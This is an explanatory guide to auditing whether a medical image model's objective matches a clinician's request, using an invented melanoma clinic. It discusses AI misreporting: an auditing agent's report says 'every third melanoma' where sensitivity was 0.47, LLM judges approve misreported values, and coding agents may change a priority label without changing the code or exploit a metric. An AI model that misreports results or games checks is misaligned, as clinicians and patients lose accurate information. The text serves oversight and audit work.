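*From Sentiment to Signal* proposes that clinicians and developers agree on an alert budget before training. In its example, a 20-bed intensive care unit scores every patient six times a day, for 120 scores. If staff will accept two alerts a day, the model may flag at most 1.7% of scores. The same calculation for the invented clinic gives 1,560 biopsies a year, or 15.6% of lesions, which rules out B before training. The developer should also ask what share of flags must be correct for clinicians to keep acting on them.

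### From symptom to cause

Several mistakes from earlier stages of development, such as counting a priority twice or relying on a shortcut, cause some of the same symptoms. The table pairs each symptom with a likely cause and the check that can confirm it.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic finds more melanomas but no fewer thick ones | The target includes many harmless melanomas | Report invasive and in situ melanomas separately, and compare rates of thick melanoma over several years |
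| Most apparent errors are borderline lesions | Unreliable labels | Have two more pathologists read a sample without seeing the first diagnosis |
| Melanomas turn up among lesions labelled benign | Nobody biopsied these lesions | Follow up a random sample of unbiopsied lesions with later photographs and cancer records |
| The misses resemble each other | A weak subgroup | Calculate sensitivity and its confidence interval for that subgroup, with more cases if necessary |
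| The test score is about two standard errors below the validation score | Over-selection | Count the candidates tried, and compare the finalists on unused patients |
| The score jumps after one change, or is far higher than on the test set | Leaked data or an exploited metric | Search for shared patients and near-duplicates, read the code, and repeat the evaluation with labels the agent cannot see |
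| Biopsy waiting times grow | An unstated capacity limit | Compare flags per week with biopsies per week |
| Clinicians dismiss many flags | Too many false alarms, or good clinical reasons | Record the reasons, and follow up the dismissed lesions |
| The model flags almost every lesion | A priority counted twice | Calculate the effective harm ratio from the class weight, sampling and threshold |
| Scores rise when ink or a ruler is visible | A shortcut | Photograph the same lesions with and without it |
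| Results are good per image but poor per patient | The metric uses the wrong unit | Combine the scores as the clinic does, then recalculate the metric |

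## Auditing the objective from the request to the deployed model

Most symptoms of a mistranslated priority appear only after developers have trained a model or a clinic has used it. A clinic can catch many mistakes earlier by auditing the objective itself. Someone outside the development team compares what the clinician asked for with what the code rewards and what the finished model does. The auditor can work from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

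1. Trace each phrase of the request to the specification, the code and a test result.
2. Restate the objective from the code alone, and let the clinician compare it with the request.
3. Reverse the priority, and see whether the pipeline changes.
4. Repeat the translation, and count how often the choices agree.
5. Work out the harm ratio that the model acts on, and compare it with the stated one.
6. Examine the model's errors.

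The first two checks need only documents and code. For the next two, the developer or coding agent has to write the specification again but doesn't have to train a model at first. The last two need the model's predictions on test images.

### Tracing each phrase

The invented clinic's request has only four words, and each part of it should lead to something the auditor can test.

| Phrase | Specification | Code | Test result |
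|---|---|---|---|
| "melanomas" | Invasive and in situ, as diagnosed by a pathologist | The rule that turns pathology reports into labels | Labels match a second reading of 50 reports |
| "miss" | A melanoma that the model does not flag, using the highest score if there are several photographs | The function that combines scores | A test lesion with scores of 0.2% and 3% gets a flag |
| "Do not" | A harm ratio of 99, a floor of 95% and a cap of 3,200 biopsies | The primary metric and the 1% threshold | 190 of 200 melanomas found, with 3,130 biopsies per 10,000 lesions |

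The auditor should also work backward, tracing every setting that can shift the balance between misses and biopsies to a line of the specification. These settings include class weights, sampling ratios, the rule for stopping training and the treatment of unreadable photographs. If a setting has no such line, a developer or agent chose it without the clinician. Some settings, such as the default α of 0.25 in PyTorch's focal loss, never appear in the developer's own code, so the auditor should print the values in use while the program runs.

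Labelled examples can help check that code matches the text it is based on. In *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one agent turned plain-language intensive care guidelines into Python functions, and a second ran each function on patients with known answers. The system accepted a function once more than 90% of its answers were right, and otherwise sent the errors back for another attempt. Hospitals define conditions such as sepsis differently, and local examples help settle which definition the code should follow.

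The clinic could test its primary metric in the same way, using the dermatologist's paired choices as examples. The metric has to rank point B above point A, and also above a model that finds one more melanoma but causes 180 more unneeded biopsies. Net benefit at a ratio of 99 passes both tests, while balanced accuracy fails the first. The clinic should require every example to pass, because a function that always answers "no" would meet a 90% rule for any rare disease.

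### Restating the objective from the code

Tracing depends on how the auditor interprets the request, so the clinician needs a way to check the objective directly. A second person or a language model can read the code and describe in ordinary language what it rewards. This reader should not see the request or the manual. The auditor should first remove comments and rename variables such as "melanoma_priority", because they can repeat the clinician's words even when the code does something else.

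Suppose the code selects models by AUC, trains on balanced batches and flags lesions that score above 0.5. A useful restatement would be "The code keeps the model that most often scores a melanoma above a harmless lesion. It then recommends a biopsy for every lesion with more than a 2% chance of melanoma. In a year with 200 melanomas, we expect about 40 misses and 980 unneeded biopsies." The dermatologist, who preferred point B to this trade-off, would probably object. A vaguer restatement, such as "the model balances sensitivity and specificity", would not show her the trade-off.

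A busy clinician may approve any fluent restatement, so the auditor can prepare three, one from the real code and two from copies with different harm ratios, and ask which one matches the request. A clinician who guesses has a one in three chance of being right, and three clinicians guessing independently would all be right about 4% of the time.

### Reversing and repeating the request

To test whether the priority has any effect, the auditor gives the developer or agent a reversed request, such as "Avoid unneeded biopsies, even if we sometimes catch a melanoma late." The harm ratio should fall and the threshold should rise. With a ratio of 10, for example, the threshold would be 9% instead of 1%. The definition of melanoma and the split of patients between training and test sets should stay the same.

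If a request to prioritize sensitivity and a request to prioritize specificity both lead to AUC as the primary metric and a threshold of 0.5, the agent has not turned the clinician's priority into a metric or threshold. The auditor should compare the code as well as the completed forms, since an agent could change the entry "prioritize sensitivity" to "prioritize specificity" and leave the program unchanged. Training both versions once is also useful, because the effect of a class weight can fade during training. A third request with no stated priority helps to separate the effect of the clinician's words from the agent's defaults.

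A pipeline can pass the reversal test and still use the wrong ratio. An agent that chose a ratio of 1,000 for the original request and 1 for the reversed one would have moved in the right direction both times.

For the repetition test, the auditor submits the same request many times in separate sessions and records the primary metric, harm ratio and threshold. If n runs produce several different choices, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the numbers of runs that made each choice, then

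share of pairs that agree = sum of nᵢ × (nᵢ − 1) / [n × (n − 1)]

Suppose 12 of 20 runs choose net benefit at a ratio of about 99, five choose balanced accuracy and three choose F2. Then only 42% of pairs of runs agree on the metric. But balanced accuracy and F2 both score point A highest in the invented clinic, so 49% of pairs agree on the operating point. The second figure matters more to patients, because different metrics can lead to the same decisions.

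The auditor should run this test with the clinician's sentence alone and again with the full specification. If agreement rises from 49% to 100%, the numbers in the specification caused the increase, and nobody should start the agent without them. Even after 20 identical choices, the agent could still choose differently in up to 14% of future runs (95% confidence). Translating the request once, checking the result and keeping the code is therefore safer than letting an agent translate it again for each new version of the model.

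### The harm ratio that the model acts on

A specification can state a harm ratio of 99 while the model's decisions imply a different one. The auditor can estimate the implied ratio from the settings, the lesions near the threshold, or the operating points that the team accepted and rejected.

The calculation from the settings extends the formula for class weights:

r = w × s × (1 − t) / t

Here w is the class weight, s is the factor by which sampling multiplied the odds of melanoma, and t is the score threshold. A team that uses a weight of 7, balanced batches (s = 49) and a threshold of 50% has a ratio of 343, even if each choice seemed moderate. If developers have recalibrated the scores to true probabilities, w and s drop out and the ratio is (1 − t) / t. The formula fails if the scores do not respond to the weights as expected, so the auditor should check the result against outcomes.

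That check uses the lesions that scored close to the threshold. If a share p of them are melanomas, the threshold implies a ratio of (1 − p) / p. With 6 melanomas among 600 such lesions, p is 1% and the ratio is 99. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 45 to 270, so this sample would be consistent with a ratio of 65 but would rule out 19.

An auditor can use the operating points to find a range for the harm ratio implied by a team's choice, without access to the code. A team that chose B over A accepted 65 unneeded biopsies for each additional melanoma detected, and by not going on to C it declined to accept 490. If the same team claims a harm ratio of 19, which would have led it to choose A, either the claim or the threshold is wrong.

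The mismatch does not show which of the two the team should correct. The clinician may have meant that an average of 19 biopsies per melanoma found would be acceptable, and the developer may have recorded this average as a harm ratio. In that case, point B would be acceptable to the clinician, since it needs 16.5 biopsies per melanoma found. The auditor should show the clinician both operating points again before anyone moves the threshold.

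The comparison also needs repeating at each new site. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes an audit of a hip-fracture detector in which sensitivity had dropped at the operating point the developers had set in advance. Lower sensitivity at the same threshold gives clinicians a different trade-off from the one they accepted.

### Reading the errors

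The hip-fracture audit followed a method that Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. It has five stages:

- Scoping: auditors define the intended use and the intended effect on patients, and name any outcome that must never happen.
- Mapping: they list the ways in which the system and the clinical pathway around it could fail, and rank the risks.
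- Artifact collection: they gather the model, the test data, descriptions of the datasets and earlier evaluations.
- Testing: they study individual errors, compare subgroups and try inputs that are likely to cause failures.
- Reflection: they decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the system.

Clinicians can do much of this without the developer's code, provided they can submit new images and see the results.

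To rank risks in the mapping stage, the hip-fracture auditors scored the severity and frequency of each one from 1 to 4. If auditors multiply such scores, as is common in engineering, a catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months and a minor one that happens several times a day both get 4. If "several" means three, about 550 minor failures count as much as one catastrophe, which is another harm ratio that nobody chose. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the combined number as a measure of safety and recommend using it only to decide which risks to look at first.

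Auditors begin the testing stage by reading every false positive and false negative they can get, looking for common features. In the hip-fracture audit, many errors were in patients with abnormal bones or joints. The auditors then labelled all such cases and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Because small subgroups and repeated comparisons produce chance findings, Liu and colleagues advise confirming any pattern in a larger sample.

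An auditor can check the same errors to see whether each miss was part of the agreed trade-off. A melanoma that scored 0.9% fell just below the threshold, and the clinic accepted some misses of this kind when it chose a ratio of 99. A melanoma that scored 0.01% suggests a gap in the training data or a wrong label, and moving the threshold would hardly help. If a melanoma was missed because software rejected the photograph before the model could score it, that suggests the specification lacks a requirement.

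The auditor can check the misses as a group by adding up the predicted probabilities of all the lesions the model cleared. At point B the model clears 6,870 lesions, of which 10 are melanomas. If the probabilities add up to about 10, the number of misses is consistent with the risk the clinic agreed to. If they add up to 4, the model has underestimated the risk in these lesions, since correct probabilities with that total would lead to 10 or more misses by chance less than 1% of the time.

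Liu and colleagues also describe hard-stop thresholds, minimum performance levels that the parties agree on in advance. If the model falls below one, the clinic stops using it immediately. Because the threshold is already set, the clinic does not have to argue about the harm ratio during an incident.

### An auditing agent and its report

Testing a model on altered images usually takes some programming. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, built an agent called ModelAuditor that runs these tests. The user supplies a trained model and a sample of images, and answers questions about the clinic. Two sub-agents, one proposing and one criticising, debate which metrics to use and then which of 22 simulated changes to apply, such as changes in brightness, blur or compression. The program measures the model's performance under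 each chosen change, and the agent writes a report in plain language. An audit takes 5 to 10 minutes and costs about half a dollar.

Kuhn and Buettner report that the chosen metrics fully matched the recommendations of *Metrics Reloaded*. However, the agent's instructions came from the same guidance, so the match mostly confirms that it followed them. In a published extract from one debate, a sub-agent calls specificity less important for a task where false negatives matter most, then agrees to include it. The final list also contains balanced accuracy, AUC and average precision, among others. The sub-agents resolved their disagreement by adding metrics, and the list has no harm ratio for choosing between two models when each does better on some metrics.

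The first test case was a melanoma classifier that had done very well in the 2020 ISIC challenge. The user said that rural clinics would use it with smartphone cameras. Its sensitivity fell from 0.59 to 0.47 under modest changes in brightness. According to ModelAuditor's report to the user, the model "would miss every third melanoma" under typical clinic lighting, and Kuhn and Buettner give the same fraction when describing the result.

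A sensitivity of 0.47 means the model misses more than half of melanomas. It would miss 106 out of 200, rather than the 67 implied by "every third". It would miss 82 even without the change in brightness, so lighting doesn't explain most of the misses. The drop in sensitivity is a fifth of the melanomas the model had been finding, so the two figures don't give one third however they are read.

Priorities can therefore get lost when results are described in plain language, as well as when the priorities are turned into code. A clinician who relied on this sentence would underestimate the misses and might expect better lamps to prevent most of them. A clinic can reduce the risk by having a program insert the counts into the report and letting the agent write only the explanation. Someone should then check that each fraction in the explanation matches a count.

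By default, ModelAuditor tests a tenth of the images. If the invented clinic supplied its test set, that sample would contain about 20 melanomas, and a drop from 12 detected to 9 could easily be due to chance. Kuhn and Buettner found further support in photographs from other hospitals, on which the classifier's AUC fell by more than 15%. Those photographs also differed in cropping and background, so the drop can't be attributed to lighting alone.

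### Language models as reviewers

A clinic might want a language model to restate the objective or look for mistakes in the code. No study appears to have tested this on the training code of medical image models. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested six language models as judges of agents that work with simulated patient records.

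Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one planted error, such as a tenfold dose or a skipped laboratory check. The main measure, paired discrimination, was the share of faulty runs that a judge flagged minus the share of their correct originals that it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. The table gives averages for judges instructed to check each step.

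| What the judge saw | Discrimination if the error left the final answer unchanged | Discrimination if it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A reviewer who reads only a model's manual and its final AUC is in much the same position as the judges in the first row. To find a mistranslated priority, the reviewer needs the code, the settings and the predictions for individual lesions. The agent's explanations did not help the judges overall and made them worse at noticing values the agent had misreported, which is another reason to remove comments before the restatement test.

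Misreported values were the hardest errors to detect, even for judges with all the evidence. A majority of the six judges caught only 35% of them. In nine of 40 reviewed verdicts of "safe", the judge's own explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. A language model might therefore approve the report even after reading the figure of 0.47 next to "every third melanoma".

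Adding more judges helped little, because they tended to make the same mistakes. The best single judge had a discrimination of 0.81, and all six together reached about 0.85. Medical training did not help either. MedGemma, a medically trained model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses, and the other five judges missed none.

A majority vote of the judges found 87% of the planted errors, a simple rule-based checker found 71%, and the two together found 97%. The study could not measure the checker's false alarms, because only correct runs that passed the checker were included. False alarms would matter in practice because, if only 1% of runs contained an error, about three in four warnings from the best judge would be false.

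A rule-based checker could calculate the harm ratio from the settings, compare the deployed threshold with the specification, and search for patients who appear in both the training and test sets. The language model could handle what rules cannot, such as checking whether the restatement means the same as the request.

A clinic can test its reviewer by planting errors in the training code. It could make 20 copies with one mistranslation each, such as a priority counted twice or AUC used in place of net benefit, and mix them with 20 correct copies. A reviewer that flags 17 of the faulty copies and 2 of the correct ones has a discrimination of 0.75 (17/20 − 2/20). Real mistakes may be subtler than planted ones, so this figure is probably optimistic.

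### Legal and reporting requirements

Some of this work may become required documentation for medical AI in Europe. Under the EU AI Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must state what the system "is designed to optimise for", along with the main design choices and the reasons for them (European Commission, *Annex IV*). Makers must also describe their metrics, explain why these are appropriate for the system, and supply test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

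These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that simplifies documentation for smaller companies, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Freshfields gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in medical devices.

The details could change before then. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, notes that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to device makers. But a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) provides for the Commission to limit duties where product law already gives equivalent protection. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that a separate proposal would move the requirements into the device regulations. According to the Council of the EU,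 the European Parliament was aiming in mid-2026 to vote on its position on that proposal in early 2027.

The FDA's 2026 rules for optical skin cancer devices require a clinical justification for specificity, which a documented harm ratio could support.

Researchers who publish their results also have reporting guidelines to follow. SPIRIT-AI, for clinical trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI, for trial reports, require them to analyse the model's errors, as Liu and colleagues point out. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for studies of prediction models, and STARD-AI is one for studies of diagnostic accuracy.

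Under Annex IV, a maker could state that its system optimises AUC and give a general reason for that choice without mentioning that a clinician had asked for a system that does not miss melanomas. The annex requires makers to explain trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopt to comply with the Act, but it does not require the clinician's original words, a harm ratio, or a clinician's confirmation that the objective matches the request. The FDA rules and the reporting guidelines do not appear to require these either, so a clinic that wants them has to ask for them in its contract or keep its own record.

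### A filled-in audit record

The invented clinic's record could fit on one page.

| Item | Finding | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician request | "Do not miss melanomas." | None |
| Version audited | First release, with a frozen threshold of 1% on recalibrated probabilities | Repeat the audit after any change |
| Trace | Ten of eleven settings lead back to the specification. Developers had chosen when to stop training by validation loss. | Choose the stopping point by net benefit at r = 99, then repeat the test on new images |
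| Restatement | The lead dermatologist picked the right version out of three, but objected that the code treats unreadable photographs as harmless. | Send these patients to a dermatologist |
| Reversal | The harm ratio fell from 99 to 10 and the threshold rose from 1% to 9%. Labels and patient groups did not change. | None |
| Repetition | From the sentence alone, 12 of 20 runs chose a metric that prefers point B. With the full specification, all 20 did. | Never start the agent without the specification |
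| Harm ratio | Stated: 99. From the settings: 99. From lesions near the threshold: 45 to 270. From operating points: 65 to 490. | None |
| Test result | 190 of 200 melanomas found (95% interval 91% to 97%), with 3,130 biopsies per 10,000 lesions | None |
| Errors | The model missed three of eight nail melanomas. The probabilities of cleared lesions add up to 9, compared with 10 actual misses. | Send all nail lesions to a dermatologist, and collect more cases |
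| Code review | The language model flagged 17 of 20 planted errors and 2 of 20 correct copies. | A person also reads the metric and threshold code |
| Hard stop | Stop using the model if it flags fewer than 25% of lesions in a month, or finds fewer than 180 of the last 200 melanomas. | Check every month |
| Decision | The clinic will not use the model until developers have corrected the stopping rule and repeated the test. | Signed by the lead dermatologist and an auditor from outside the development team |
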